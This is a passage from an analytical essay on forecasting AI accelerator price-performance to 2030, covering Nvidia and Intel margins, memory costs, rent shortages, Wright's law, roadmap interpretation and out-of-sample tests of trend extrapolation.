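Expectations can also change the purchase price while the rent stays the same. If owners stop expecting the price to fall, a rent of $12,000 justifies paying $12,000 ÷ 0.20 = $60,000 for the chip. Expectations did shift in this direction. According to SemiAnalysis, most of the industry expected H100 rents to drop considerably as Blackwell chips arrived, but by early 2026 some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

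The formula assumes that anyone can buy a chip and rent it out, so competition keeps rents equal to costs. During a shortage, companies that bought chips early can charge rents above their costs. Rents then depend on how much the computing is worth to customers, and chip prices follow rents.

Some of the increase in 2026 also came from markups. SemiAnalysis reports that manufacturers raised AI server prices by much more than component costs had risen, to protect themselves against further cost increases. The higher prices led some operators to delay or abandon new data centers, which left fewer GPUs to rent and pushed rents up again.

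### How much of Nvidia's price is margin

Companies usually report gross margins instead of markups. If production cost is a fair estimate of marginal cost,

*markup = 1 ÷ (1 − gross margin)*

At an 80 percent margin, an accelerator's price is 5 times its cost, and at 85 percent it is 6.7 times. Raising the margin from 80 to 85 percent raises the price by a third if the cost stays the same.

Nvidia's margin may have fallen by about that much between the H100 and the B200. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put the H100's gross margin above 85 percent in 2024. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a margin of about 80 percent for the B200, which implies a price of $32,000. The table combines these figures with Epoch AI's 2024 price for the H100 and assumes an H100 margin of exactly 85 percent.

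| | H100 | B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $28,000 | $32,000 | 1.14 |
| Production cost | $4,200 | $6,400 | 1.52 |
| Markup | 6.7 | 5 | 0.75 |
| FP8 speed per dollar of price (H100 = 1) | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| FP8 speed per dollar of production cost (H100 = 1) | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Buyers got 2.2 times as much performance per dollar, but performance per dollar of production cost rose only 1.6-fold. The lower markup accounts for the rest, which is 37 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This share is very uncertain because the two margins come from different cost models. If the H100's margin had also been 80 percent, the markup would have contributed nothing.

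Falling markups can't raise price-performance indefinitely. If Nvidia sold its chips at production cost, their price-performance would rise fivefold, equal to 4.7 years of progress at the FP16 trend of 41 percent a year. The practical limit is lower because production cost excludes research and design, which Nvidia also has to pay for.

### Comparing Google's chips with Nvidia's

Differences in margins also distort comparisons between sellers. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e at its late-2025 procurement cost delivers 5.88 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, while Nvidia's GB300 at its sale price delivers only 2.33 times.

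If Nvidia's margin on the GB300 is 80 percent, as on the B200, the GB300 would score 2.33 × 5 = 11.7 at production cost, about twice the TPU's score at procurement cost. But the TPU's procurement cost includes Broadcom's margin. If that margin were 50 percent (an invented figure), the TPU would score 11.8 at production cost, about the same as the GB300.

Other differences remain even when both chips are priced at cost. The GB300's score relies on FP4, and peak figures don't reflect how well software uses each chip. Google also pays for its design work separately, whereas Nvidia has to recover its design costs through its chip prices.

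The lower cost is an advantage for Google, but a company that replaces Nvidia's chips with its own can eliminate Nvidia's margin from its costs only once. Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and the prices they charge would allow a fairer comparison.

### Intel's margins in the 1990s

Falling margins made technical progress in Intel's processors look faster than it was. Intel's gross margin on processors fell from 88 percent in 1993 to 73 percent in 1999, partly because of stronger competition. These figures come from *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2002), which used estimates of Intel's prices, sales and production costs from the research firm MicroDesign Resources.

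Aizcorbe wanted an index of quality-adjusted costs to compare with the usual price index. A matched-model index of costs would never have changed, because the research firm estimated the cost of each chip only once. Aizcorbe instead removed markups from the price index:

*change in cost-based index = change in price index − change in average log markup*

This assumes that markups don't affect the measured improvement in quality. The table gives average changes per quarter, not per year.

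| Period | Price index | Cost-based index |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–99 | −24.4% | −20.8% |
| 1996 | −22.8% | −24.4% |
| 1998 | −37.7% | −25.7% |

Over the whole period, falling markups account for 3.6 points of the 24.4-point price decline, or about 15 percent. In 1998, when the recession in Asia began to weaken demand, they account for almost a third. In 1996 the price index fell more slowly than the cost-based one, so prices understated progress that year.

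The result depends on which costs are included. Aizcorbe's data cover labor, materials and equipment depreciation, but exclude design and research. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel included design and research costs and covered all of Intel's businesses, and found that the company's markup rose slightly between the first and second halves of the 1990s.

Nvidia's estimated margin on the B200 is close to Intel's 1995 margin of 82 percent. If Nvidia's margin fell from 80 to 73 percent over four years, prices would drop by 26 percent with no change in production costs. This alone would raise price-performance by about 8 percent a year, but only until the margin stopped falling.

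### The chip price increase after 2020

*Investment-Goods Market Power and Capital Accumulation* (Bertolotti, Lanteri and Villa, 2024, revised July 2026) attributes much more of the price increase after the pandemic to marginal cost than to markups. By 2023, US semiconductor prices, adjusted for general inflation, were 20 percent above their 2012–19 trend, and equipment prices were 7 percent above theirs.

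Bertolotti and colleagues model a country that buys chips from three identical manufacturers, which stand for foundries such as TSMC and Samsung. Each manufacturer's marginal cost rises with output, as it would when factories approach full capacity. The manufacturers also know that every chip they sell today reduces demand later, because the buyer will still have it. The model simulates a surge in demand large enough to raise chip prices by 20 percent.

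In this simulation, marginal cost rises by 18 percent, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the price increase. Markups rise from about 16 percent to 18.5 percent above marginal cost. When Bertolotti and colleagues simulate higher production costs instead of higher demand, markups fall and firms buy fewer chips. Actual sales rose, so demand must have played a large part.

Marginal cost rises in the model because manufacturers are making more chips than their factories can produce cheaply, not because their technology has gotten worse. After the initial jump, prices fall partway back as buyers build up their stock of equipment.

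This split comes from a simulation, not from measured costs, and it depends on how steeply costs rise with output. Bertolotti and colleagues chose a slope that gives the manufacturers profits of about 30 percent of sales, in line with the accounts of TSMC and Samsung. The result also applies to foundries, whose markup in the model is about 1.2, and not to accelerator designers such as Nvidia, whose markup is around 5. Markups could therefore play a larger role in 2026 accelerator prices.

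### When AI demand drives general chip prices

AI demand for memory and manufacturing capacity raises prices for other chip buyers, which complicates using general chip prices to predict accelerator prices, since each affects the other. SemiAnalysis describes how neoclouds respond to rising accelerator rents by ordering more hardware before it becomes more expensive, which tightens supply further.

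An invented example shows how an AI boom can mislead a forecaster. In a normal year, general chip prices fall by 5 log points and accelerator prices fall by 30. In a boom year, AI demand makes general chip prices rise by 10 points, while accelerator prices fall by only 10. The annual price change is therefore 15 points higher in the boom year for general chips and 20 points higher for accelerators. A forecaster who fits a line through the two years will expect each extra point of change in general prices to add 1.33 points to the change in accelerator prices.

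Suppose general chip prices then stop falling for a technical reason, such as a delayed process node. The fitted line predicts that accelerator prices will fall 6.7 points less each year. But if chip inputs make up 25 percent of an accelerator's cost, the formula for inherited progress implies an effect of only 1.25 points. The forecaster has mistaken the effect of AI demand on both prices for an effect of one price on the other.

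To estimate the real effect, a forecaster needs changes in chip prices that AI demand didn't cause, such as those caused by an earthquake that stops chip factories. Bertolotti and colleagues mention both an earthquake in Taiwan and the growth of AI as possible reasons for rising semiconductor prices in 2024, which illustrates how hard it is to isolate such changes.

### Ways to remove margins and shortages

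Better price data would settle some of the disagreement over rents. S&P Global Energy has started publishing daily US rental prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible service. Consistent definitions make these prices easier to compare, but the prices still rise in a shortage.

A baseline from before the AI boom, such as the 2012–19 trend that Bertolotti and colleagues use, avoids the effect of recent AI demand. But technical progress may have slowed since then, and the old trend can't show how much of a price difference comes from that and how much from a shortage. If prices are 20 percent above the trend and a shortage explains the whole difference, they should fall by 17 percent relative to the trend when the shortage ends. If slower technical progress explains half of the difference on a log scale, they should fall by only 9 percent.

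Forecasters can also replace the sale price with an estimate of production cost, as Aizcorbe did. This removes the designer's margin but not those of its suppliers, including HBM makers. The estimates are also uncertain. Companies don't publish many of the exact figures, so for the B200, Epoch AI had to combine company disclosures with analysts' estimates and prices inferred from taking products apart.

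Technical measures such as operations per joule do not use prices. But they show different rates of progress, just as computing capacity and the capacity to run AI agents grew at very different rates, and none of them covers everything a buyer pays for. Operations per chip, for example, can rise just because the chip uses more silicon and memory. To combine all these inputs in one measure, a forecaster has to weight each one, usually by its price.

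One compromise is to hold input prices constant. Epoch AI estimates that the B200's HBM costs about $2,900. If HBM prices doubled, the chip's production cost would rise from $6,400 to $9,300, but its cost at the old input prices would still be $6,400. Performance divided by this constant-price cost would not change during a memory shortage, and it would still improve if a designer got more computing from the same amount of memory. This measure would leave out real progress in making memory cheaper, so a forecaster would have to estimate that separately.

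## Producing the forecast

A forecaster can extend the accelerator trend on its own, forecast chips in general and then add the accelerator gap, or forecast each source of progress separately and combine the results. Extending the trend requires only one price-performance series, while forecasting each source separately requires half a dozen estimates, any of which can be wrong.

### Extrapolating the accelerator series alone

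The only input is a yearly series of accelerator price-performance, measured the same way throughout. The forecaster takes logarithms, averages the yearly changes, and adds that average to the latest value once for every year ahead. The model behind this is a random walk with drift:

*log price-performance this year = last year's value + μ + noise*

The drift, μ, is the average yearly gain, and the noise is a random surprise with standard deviation σ. The model treats surprises as permanent, so if a supply problem leaves accelerators 10 percent below their expected price-performance, the forecaster expects price-performance to grow at the old rate from that lower level. A forecaster who extends a fitted trend line expects it to return to the line. For Epoch AI's series, extending the fitted line gives a forecast 8 percent lower than starting from the actual figure for late 2025.

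Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, apply the model to the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. A forecast τ years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, has an error variance of

*σ² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)*

The τ in the brackets comes from future surprises, which accumulate. The τ² ÷ *m* comes from error in the estimated drift. If that estimate is 5 log points a year too high, a five-year forecast is 25 points too high, so this term grows with the square of the horizon.

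For a five-year forecast, the bracket is 5 + 25 ÷ 18 = 6.4 with 18 years of history, but 14.1 with Epoch AI's series, which covers only 2.75 years. Quarterly data help to estimate σ but not the drift, because the drift is the average change, which depends only on the first and last values.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, with the drift estimated from five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. The model fit well once they let part of one year's surprise carry over into the next. Forecasts also improved when they used more history, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they report. This favors a long accelerator series over a short one, unless the trend has changed.

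Few accelerator series are long enough to estimate σ well. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile, with σ roughly equal to 0.02 + 0.76 × μ. At 37 percent growth, μ is 0.315 and σ is about 0.26. Epoch AI's data contain only two full yearly changes, gains of 23 and 91 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.31 in logarithms. That is close to the 0.32 the formula gives for 49 percent growth, but two changes are too few to confirm the formula.

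The most common error in this procedure is to extend a short trend too far without giving an interval. Zheng and colleagues project their FP16 trend, based on GPUs from 2016 to 2024, to 2045. The price of a trillion operations per second would fall from $18 in 2025 to about 1.4 cents. With eight yearly changes and a horizon of 20 years, the bracket is 20 + 50 = 70, where the 50 comes from uncertainty about the drift. Even without carryover between years, an 80 percent interval would run from about 0.06 to 33 cents.

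### Wright's law

Wright's law makes progress depend on production instead of time. The cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output, the total quantity ever made, doubles. In logarithms,

*change in log cost = ω × change in log cumulative output + noise*

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates ω for 51 products. For transistors it is −0.85, so each doubling of cumulative output cut the cost by 44 percent. For DRAM it is −0.68, a cut of 38 percent.

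If cumulative output grows exponentially, its logarithm rises by the same amount *r* every year. The formula then predicts that log cost changes by ω × *r* every year, a constant drift. For transistors, ω was −0.849 and *r* was 0.582, so the predicted yearly change was −0.494, close to the actual average of −0.498. No statistical test could determine from such data whether time or production caused the change in cost.

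Uneven yearly production does little to distinguish forecasts based on production from those based on time, because adding up output over many years smooths the variation. The standard deviation of growth in DRAM output was 25 log points for yearly output but only 13 for cumulative output. Lafond and colleagues found that the two kinds of forecast usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

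The two laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose cumulative accelerator output has doubled every year while price-performance grew 37 percent a year. If cumulative output then doubles only every two years, Wright's law predicts that price-performance will grow 17 percent a year, a 2.2-fold increase over five years. Extending the time trend gives a 4.8-fold increase.

This matters for accelerators because today's growth in spending can't continue indefinitely. But using Wright's law requires a forecast of output, which Lafond and colleagues treated as known in their tests. It also assumes that production lowers costs, but part of the relationship may run the other way, with lower prices raising sales. For a forecast to 2030, Wright's law is most useful as a warning of what could happen if the AI boom slows.

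### Adding the accelerator gap to a general baseline

The forecaster needs an accelerator series and a general chip series for the same years, plus a baseline forecast of the general series. The forecaster subtracts general growth from accelerator growth in each year, averages the differences to get the gap, and adds the gap to the baseline forecast.

If the baseline forecast is just the baseline's past average, the result is the same as extending the accelerator series alone. The procedure can do better only with extra information about the baseline, such as a longer history or news that the next process node will be late.

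Even then, the gap has to be steadier than the accelerator series. If σA and σG are the standard deviations of yearly growth for accelerators and general chips, and ρ is the correlation between them, the gap has a variance of

*σA² + σG² − 2ρσAσG*

Suppose σA is 0.26 and σG is 0.10. If the correlation ρ is zero, the gap's standard deviation is 0.28, slightly more than the 0.26 for accelerators alone, so the baseline only adds noise. The gap's standard deviation falls to 0.23 when ρ is 0.5 and to 0.19 when ρ is 0.8. The baseline helps when ρ exceeds σG ÷ 2σA, which is 0.19 here. This means that an extra point of general progress usually comes with more than half a point of extra accelerator progress.

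When Farmer and Lafond compare solar panels with an imaginary competitor, they assume zero correlation and add the variances. Zero correlation would be a poor assumption for accelerators and other chips, which share factories and memory suppliers. But a high correlation can also mislead if it comes from AI demand raising both prices.

The typical error is to assume that any change in the baseline changes accelerator progress by the same amount. If general progress stopped and the gap between accelerators and the baseline stayed constant, accelerators would still improve 4.4-fold in five years with the official semiconductor index as the baseline, but only 1.9-fold with Intel's cost per transistor. Removing only the 9.6 percent a year that Dally attributes to the manufacturing process gives a 3.1-fold improvement. The large differences come from the assumption about what accelerators share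 with other chips, so a forecaster should state it separately.

### Cointegration

Two series are cointegrated if each can wander anywhere, but some combination of them keeps returning to a normal value. The prices of gold in London and New York are an example. Neither has a fixed level, but traders profit from any difference until it disappears.

Accelerators keep pulling ahead of general chips, so the two series can't be cointegrated in quite this simple way. But they could move apart along a steady path, with any departure from it fading over time. If accelerators were below that path, a forecaster could then expect them to catch up to it, and uncertainty about the distance between the two series would stop growing after a few years. Without cointegration, departures last and the uncertainty keeps growing.

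A stable average gap between two series doesn't show that they are cointegrated, and short series can't settle the question, so Lafond and colleagues did no rigorous tests. Their rough checks on cost and cumulative output mostly suggested no cointegration. For about half of the products, comparing the levels of the two series also risked a spurious result, because any two series with strong trends look closely related. Forecasters should therefore compare yearly changes, and assume that a departure from the usual gap will last unless they know of a reason it won't, such as a temporary shortage.

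### Forecasting the components separately

A forecast by components starts with an estimate for each source of progress, and each kind of source needs different treatment:

| Component | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Extrapolate, with smaller gains from each node |
| Chip design | Set a ceiling on known techniques and add an allowance for new ones |
| Number formats | Set a ceiling of one or two more halvings |
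| Memory bandwidth per dollar | Extrapolate |
| Interconnect | Raise it in steps when new systems arrive |
| Memory prices and markups | Assume a return to normal, and test other scenarios |

If a component is expected to return to normal, the forecaster chooses how quickly. If half of the deviation, measured on a log scale, disappears each year, a price 40 percent above normal will be about 1 percent above normal after five years. Extrapolating last year's increase would treat the effect of one shortage as a permanent trend.

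Ceilings on further gains matter most for chip design. The 37 percent annual trend for the best Nvidia GPUs compounds to a 289-fold gain in price-performance over 18 years. By Dally's estimate, complex instructions contributed a factor of 12.5, and moving from 32 to 16 bits another factor of about 2. Removing these one-time gains leaves a factor of 11.6 (289 ÷ 25), or 15 percent a year.

The forecast now depends on how many comparable ideas designers will find. If they find none, price-performance doubles in five years. If new ideas replace half of the one-time gains, measured on a log scale, it grows by a factor of 3.1 over the same period, and if they replace all of the gains, by a factor of 4.8.

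The forecaster combines the components by adding their changes in log points, subtracting the growth in costs and markups, and converting the total back into a factor. Memory bandwidth needs a separate step, because its effect depends on how much of a program's time is memory-bound.

A forecaster can easily count a gain twice when adding the components, for instance by including denser transistors under manufacturing and the matrix units they make room for under design. Another error is to assume the components are independent, which makes the interval too narrow when, for example, a shortage raises memory prices and markups at the same time. If two components each have a standard deviation of 10 log points, their sum has a standard deviation of about 14 if they are uncorrelated but 20 if they are perfectly correlated.

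### A forecast to the end of 2030

At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on accelerators bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI. If that amount grew 37 percent a year, it would be 4.8 times as large at the end of 2030, or 6.8 × 10¹². At 49 percent a year, it would be 7.3 times as large, or 1.0 × 10¹³.

Inflation accounts for part of this difference. Adjusting for inflation of 2.5 percent a year raises the rate from 37 to 40 percent and the gain from 4.8 to 5.5 times.

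Memory bandwidth per dollar, at the 7.8 percent a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, would grow only 1.5 times. The table applies the rates to programs that spend different shares of their time waiting for memory today:

| Share of time limited by memory | Gain at 37% | Gain at 49% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 times | 7.3 times |
| 20% | 3.3 times | 4.1 times |
| 50% | 2.2 times | 2.4 times |
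| All | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

For a buyer whose programs are half memory-bound, the choice between the two growth rates hardly matters. The memory trend and any changes in software matter much more.

The interval uses σ = 0.26 and the 18 yearly changes from 2007 to 2025. The standard deviation of the forecast is 0.26 × √6.4 = 0.66 in logarithms. Farmer and Lafond's adjustment for surprises that carry over from one year to the next raises it to 0.86. An 80 percent interval extends 1.28 standard deviations, or a factor of 3, each way. The central forecast of 4.8 times therefore has a range of 1.6 to 14.5 times.

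The forecast also implies about a 3 percent chance that a dollar will buy less accelerator performance in 2030 than in late 2025. For comparison, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 percent chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Most of the interval's width is due to σ, whose value comes from other technologies. If σ were 0.15, the interval would narrow to between 2.6 and 9.1 times. It also does not specifically account for one-time gains running out, so its lower half should get more weight than the formula gives it.

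### Memory prices and margins in 2030

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75.0 percent for the second quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, so its costs were a quarter of its revenue. HBM was about 63 percent of component costs in late 2025. Multiplying 63 percent by a quarter gives HBM's share of the price as about 16 percent, the same as the estimate based on total purchases. The figure is approximate because Nvidia's margin covers the whole company and the component costs cover four designers.

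The table uses these shares to adjust the forecast for 2030:

| Scenario | Price of the same chip | Gain at 37% | Gain at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 4.8 times | 7.3 times |
| HBM price doubles, passed on dollar for dollar | 1.16 | 4.2 times | 6.3 times |
| HBM price doubles, percentage markup constant | 1.63 | 3.0 times | 4.5 times |
| Gross margin falls from 75% to 60% | 0.63 | 7.7 times | 11.8 times |
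| Margin falls to 60% and HBM price doubles | 1.02 | 4.7 times | 7.2 times |

In the last row, sellers apply the lower markup to the higher cost, and the two changes nearly cancel.

The late-2025 starting point comes before most of the 2026 memory shortage, so it leaves out most of the resulting rise in memory prices. If those prices return to normal by 2030, the forecast needs no adjustment for their fall.

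Margins could move either way. Nvidia expects its gross margin to drop to 71 to 72 percent next quarter as shipments of Rubin grow, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). At 71.5 percent, its markup would fall from 4.0 to 3.5. Buyers would get 14 percent more per dollar if the drop came entirely from lower prices, but no more than before if it came entirely from Rubin costing more to make at first.

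Demand gives Nvidia little reason to cut prices yet. Observer reports that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. A fall to 60 percent would add about 10 percent a year to price-performance until 2030, but it would probably require strong competition from Google's TPUs or AMD.

### Using chip roadmaps for 2027 and 2028

Nvidia publishes its plans several years ahead. Its March 2026 roadmap, as described by Tom's Hardware, lists Rubin Ultra for 2027, with four compute dies and 1 terabyte of HBM4E memory per package. Feynman follows in 2028, with stacked dies and optical links. Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific simulation also due in 2028, has over 50,000 ordinary arithmetic cores, compared with 28,672 in Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026).

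Unlike a past trend, a roadmap shows what a company intends to build. Before using one, a forecaster has to separate physical specifications from performance claims. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) labels each figure as a specification, an Nvidia claim or the author's own hypothesis. Nvidia claims Rubin can train models 3.5 times as fast and run them 5 times as fast. The author expects a Rubin rack to be only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a GB300 rack on most programs that developers haven't specially optimized.

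The next step is to put the specifications on the same basis. When Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported 50,000 trillion FP4 operations per second for running models, five times the GB200's figure. Nvidia now lists the 50,000 trillion as a sparse figure, whereas the GB200's 10,000 trillion is dense. Rubin's dense figure is 35,000 trillion, or 3.5 times the GB200's.

Larger systems can look like better technology in the same way. Nvidia planned to put 144 Rubin Ultra packages in a new rack called Kyber, and promised at least four times the performance of a rack with 72 Blackwell packages. But Kyber would also have four times as many compute dies (144 × 4 = 576, compared with 72 × 2 = 144), so a fourfold increase in rack performance would mean no gain per die.

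Product names can add to the confusion because Nvidia has changed what their numbers count. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* describes systems called NVL144 and NVL576, which were named after Nvidia started counting dies instead of packages. Nvidia later went back to counting packages, so the Rubin system is now called NVL72, and NVL144 refers to the Kyber rack.

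A forecaster then needs a price, which roadmaps leave out. Suppose HBM accounts for 16 percent of Rubin's price, and Rubin Ultra has 3.5 times as much HBM and twice as much of everything else. If component prices and markups stayed the same, Rubin Ultra's price would be 0.84 × 2 + 0.16 × 3.5 = 2.24 times Rubin's. If it did twice as much arithmetic, arithmetic per dollar would fall by 11 percent, while HBM capacity per dollar would rise by 56 percent.

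When a chip's price is unknown, a forecaster can calculate the price that would keep it on a given trend. Rubin performs 140,000 trillion bit-operations per second. To keep to the 37 percent trend, the average dollar must buy 2.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second by the end of 2027. If buyers are then spending mostly on Rubin, it must cost about $53,000 or less. The 49 percent trend requires about $45,000 in 2025 dollars. In FP16, Rubin performs only 64,000 trillion bit-operations per second, so even the 37 percent trend would require a price of about $24,000, far below the GB200's price of about $37,000. Reports of what buyers pay will show which of these trends is continuing.

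Specifications can also change before delivery, as Rubin's memory and NVLink bandwidth did. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* reports that signal-quality problems apparently caused the NVLink cut. For memory, Nvidia originally asked suppliers for 9 gigabits per second per pin, raised its demands during 2025, and later lowered the speed from 11.7 to 9.6. The earliest plan was slightly too low and the later one too high. One generation is too little evidence for a standard downward adjustment, but a forecaster could treat the latest announced bandwidth as the upper end of a range.

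Release dates are uncertain too. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would be more than 12 months late and arrive in 2028. Nvidia's chief executive had shown the system on stage only three months earlier (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026). Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but did not address the reported delay (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026).

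How a delay changes the forecast depends on which component is late. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the Kyber delay to the circuit board that connects the parts of the rack. Rubin Ultra could still ship in the current type of rack, so the forecaster should delay the interconnect gain but not necessarily the chip. If all later chips also slipped by a year, the 2030 forecast at 37 percent growth would fall from 4.8 to 3.5 times.

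Even a chip released on schedule takes time to affect average price-performance. The GB200 and GB300 took a year to grow from 20 to 79 percent of spending. Rubin accounted for nearly $20 billion, or about 19 percent, of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. If it follows the same path, it will make up most of Nvidia's sales by late 2027. A chip released in late 2028 would have its main effect in 2029 or 2030.

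Nvidia's roadmap ends in 2028. The company extended it to 2027 in June 2024 and to 2028 the following year. In 2026 it added detail but no further years, as The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* describes. A forecaster can use the roadmap to adjust the path up to 2028, but the growth rate for 2029 and 2030 has to come from past trends or the component estimates.

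## Testing whether a separate forecast does better

Forecasters can test their methods now by picking a past date, forecasting with only the data available then, and comparing the forecast with what happened. Statisticians call this out-of-sample testing. Checking how well a trend line fits old data is a weaker test, because the same data was used to draw the line.

For accelerators, the test compares two forecasts from the same date. A separate forecast extends the accelerator trend, while a common forecast assumes that accelerators improve at the same rate as chips in general. (Adding the accelerator gap to the baseline's past average gives the same number as the separate forecast, so it needs no test of its own.) The error is

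*error in log points = 100 × ln(forecast gain ÷ actual gain)*

A forecast of twice the actual gain has an error of +69, and a forecast of half the actual gain has an error of −69.

### A test on five Nvidia chips

The table applies this to the price of a trillion FP16 operations per second. Zheng and colleagues cite the prices for the V100 and B200, and those for the A100 and H100 follow from Epoch AI's data for 2023. The common forecast assumes growth of 20 percent a year, the rate implied by Intel's cost per transistor from 2002 to 2014. Gains are relative to the previous chip.

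| Chip | Price per trillion operations per second | Actual gain | Separate forecast, history from P100 | Separate forecast, history from V100 | Common forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | $300 | – | – | – | – |
| V100 (2017) | $92 | 3.3 times | – | – | – |
| A100 (2020) | $38 | 2.4 times | 35 times | – | 1.7 times |
| H100 (2022) | $30 | 1.3 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
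| B200 (2024) | $16 | 1.9 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |

If the history starts with the P100, the separate forecast has an average error of 120 log points, compared with 24 for the common one. Most of the separate forecast's error comes from the jump when the V100 introduced Tensor Cores. In 2017 a forecaster would have had only that jump to extrapolate from, so the trend implied a 35-fold gain in three years. If the history starts with the V100 instead, the two forecasts are nearly tied on the last two chips, with average errors of 27 log points for the separate forecast and 20 for the common one.

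A strict test would also exclude some of these inputs, because the A100's price was estimated later and a forecaster in 2017 had no particular reason to choose 20 percent as the general rate.

Five or six generations are too few to show whether a separate forecast does better. A forecaster needs the first two to estimate a trend, so six generations allow only four forecasts. If both methods were equally good, the separate forecast would still win all four comparisons by luck about 6 percent of the time (one in 16). Even four wins out of four would therefore miss the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

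Using the size of the gains doesn't help much. Suppose accelerators really improve by 37 percent a year and other chips by 20 percent, with a new generation every two years, so the difference is 26.5 log points per generation. With yearly surprises of 26 log points, as in the forecast to 2030, the gain from one generation to the next has a standard deviation of 26 × √2 = 37 points. The average of five such gains has a standard error of 37 ÷ √5 = 16 points, and a conventional test would detect the difference only about 36 percent of the time. To detect it 80 percent of the time, a forecaster would need about 15 gains, or 30 years of data.

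Including more GPUs from each generation adds little new evidence, because chips that Nvidia releases together share technology and a market. Farmer and Lafond got their thousands of test forecasts by pooling 53 technologies. That tests the forecasting method, but it can't show whether accelerators need a separate forecast.

### Epoch AI's 2022 study

A published trend is a fairer starting point than one reconstructed later. In 2022, Epoch AI combined two datasets of 223 and 413 GPUs, removed duplicates, and dropped models from before 2006 because it could not verify their reported speeds. That left 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021, with performance measured in FP32.

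Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that machine learning researchers commonly used. This difference was not statistically significant, and Epoch AI thought it might have arisen only because laboratories had started buying better GPUs. The doubling time was 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best price-performance each month.

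For comparison, Epoch AI listed a doubling time of 2.32 years for CPU price-performance and 2 years for Moore's law. On that evidence, GPUs did not clearly improve faster than chips in general.

The comparison favored general chips, however. The CPU trend went back to 1940, which included decades of faster progress. The Moore's law figure was based on the assumption that speed doubles along with transistor density, and it left out prices. Intel processors priced between $200 and $299 improved by 11.5 percent a year from 2009 to 2019, roughly a third of the GPU rate. A forecaster who used that rate as the baseline would have found a gap of 21 percentage points.

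The study made no forecast, but its trends can be extended. The table shows what several rates available in 2022 would have predicted for the 2.75 years between early 2023 and late 2025. The last general rate comes from a series, reproduced by AI Impacts, in which computing per dollar rose tenfold about every five years after 1940.

| Trend known in 2022 | Growth per year | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
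| GPUs used in machine learning | 40% | 2.5 times |
| All GPUs | 33% | 2.2 times |
| Best GPU each month | 26% | 1.9 times |
| Official microprocessor index, 2009–13 | 6% | 1.2 times |
| Intel processors at $200–299, 2009–19 | 11.5% | 1.3 times |
| Intel's cost per transistor, 2002–14 | 20% | 1.7 times |
| CPUs since 1940 | 35% | 2.3 times |
| Moore's law | 41% | 2.6 times |
| All computing since 1940 | 58% | 3.5 times |

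Epoch AI's data show an actual gain of 2.5 times, or 2.1 times with the GB300 at its FP8 speed. The three GPU trends come fairly close, as do some general trends, but the other general trends are far too high or far too low. Moore's law came close partly by luck, since transistor density no longer doubles every two years.

### What changed after 2022

Later estimates show accelerator price-performance improving faster mainly because they measure performance differently. Differences in the sample and period explain little, since the rate of progress barely changed by the old measure. The speed of the 470 GPUs doubled every 2.31 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found a doubling time of 2.3 years for 47 accelerators, and Epoch AI reports the same figure for 16-bit operations without Tensor Cores, in data that include chips from 2025.

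Matrix units and shorter number formats explain much more. The 2023 study found that switching from ordinary FP32 arithmetic to FP16 on Tensor Cores made chips about ten times as fast. A tenfold gain spread over the 15 years of the 2022 sample adds 17 percent a year, enough to raise annual growth from 33 to about 54 percent. But buyers got this gain in a few large steps, and only if their software could use it.

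The 2022 study underestimated how much AI developers were gaining, but its FP32 trend predicted the next three years fairly well.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when companies could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It compared the computation required with the computation done by brains and evolution. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, so price-performance would grow 32 percent a year. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* called this too optimistic for a 50-year forecast.

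Cotra's original forecast was further off in its starting level than in its growth rate. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she raised her estimate of price-performance in 2020 nearly tenfold. She had used the V100, though the newer A100 offered two to three times as much computation per dollar. She had also used public rental prices, while large companies paid a third to a half as much, and had assumed that chips run at a third of their peak speed instead of half. She kept the growth rate, which she thought had roughly held.

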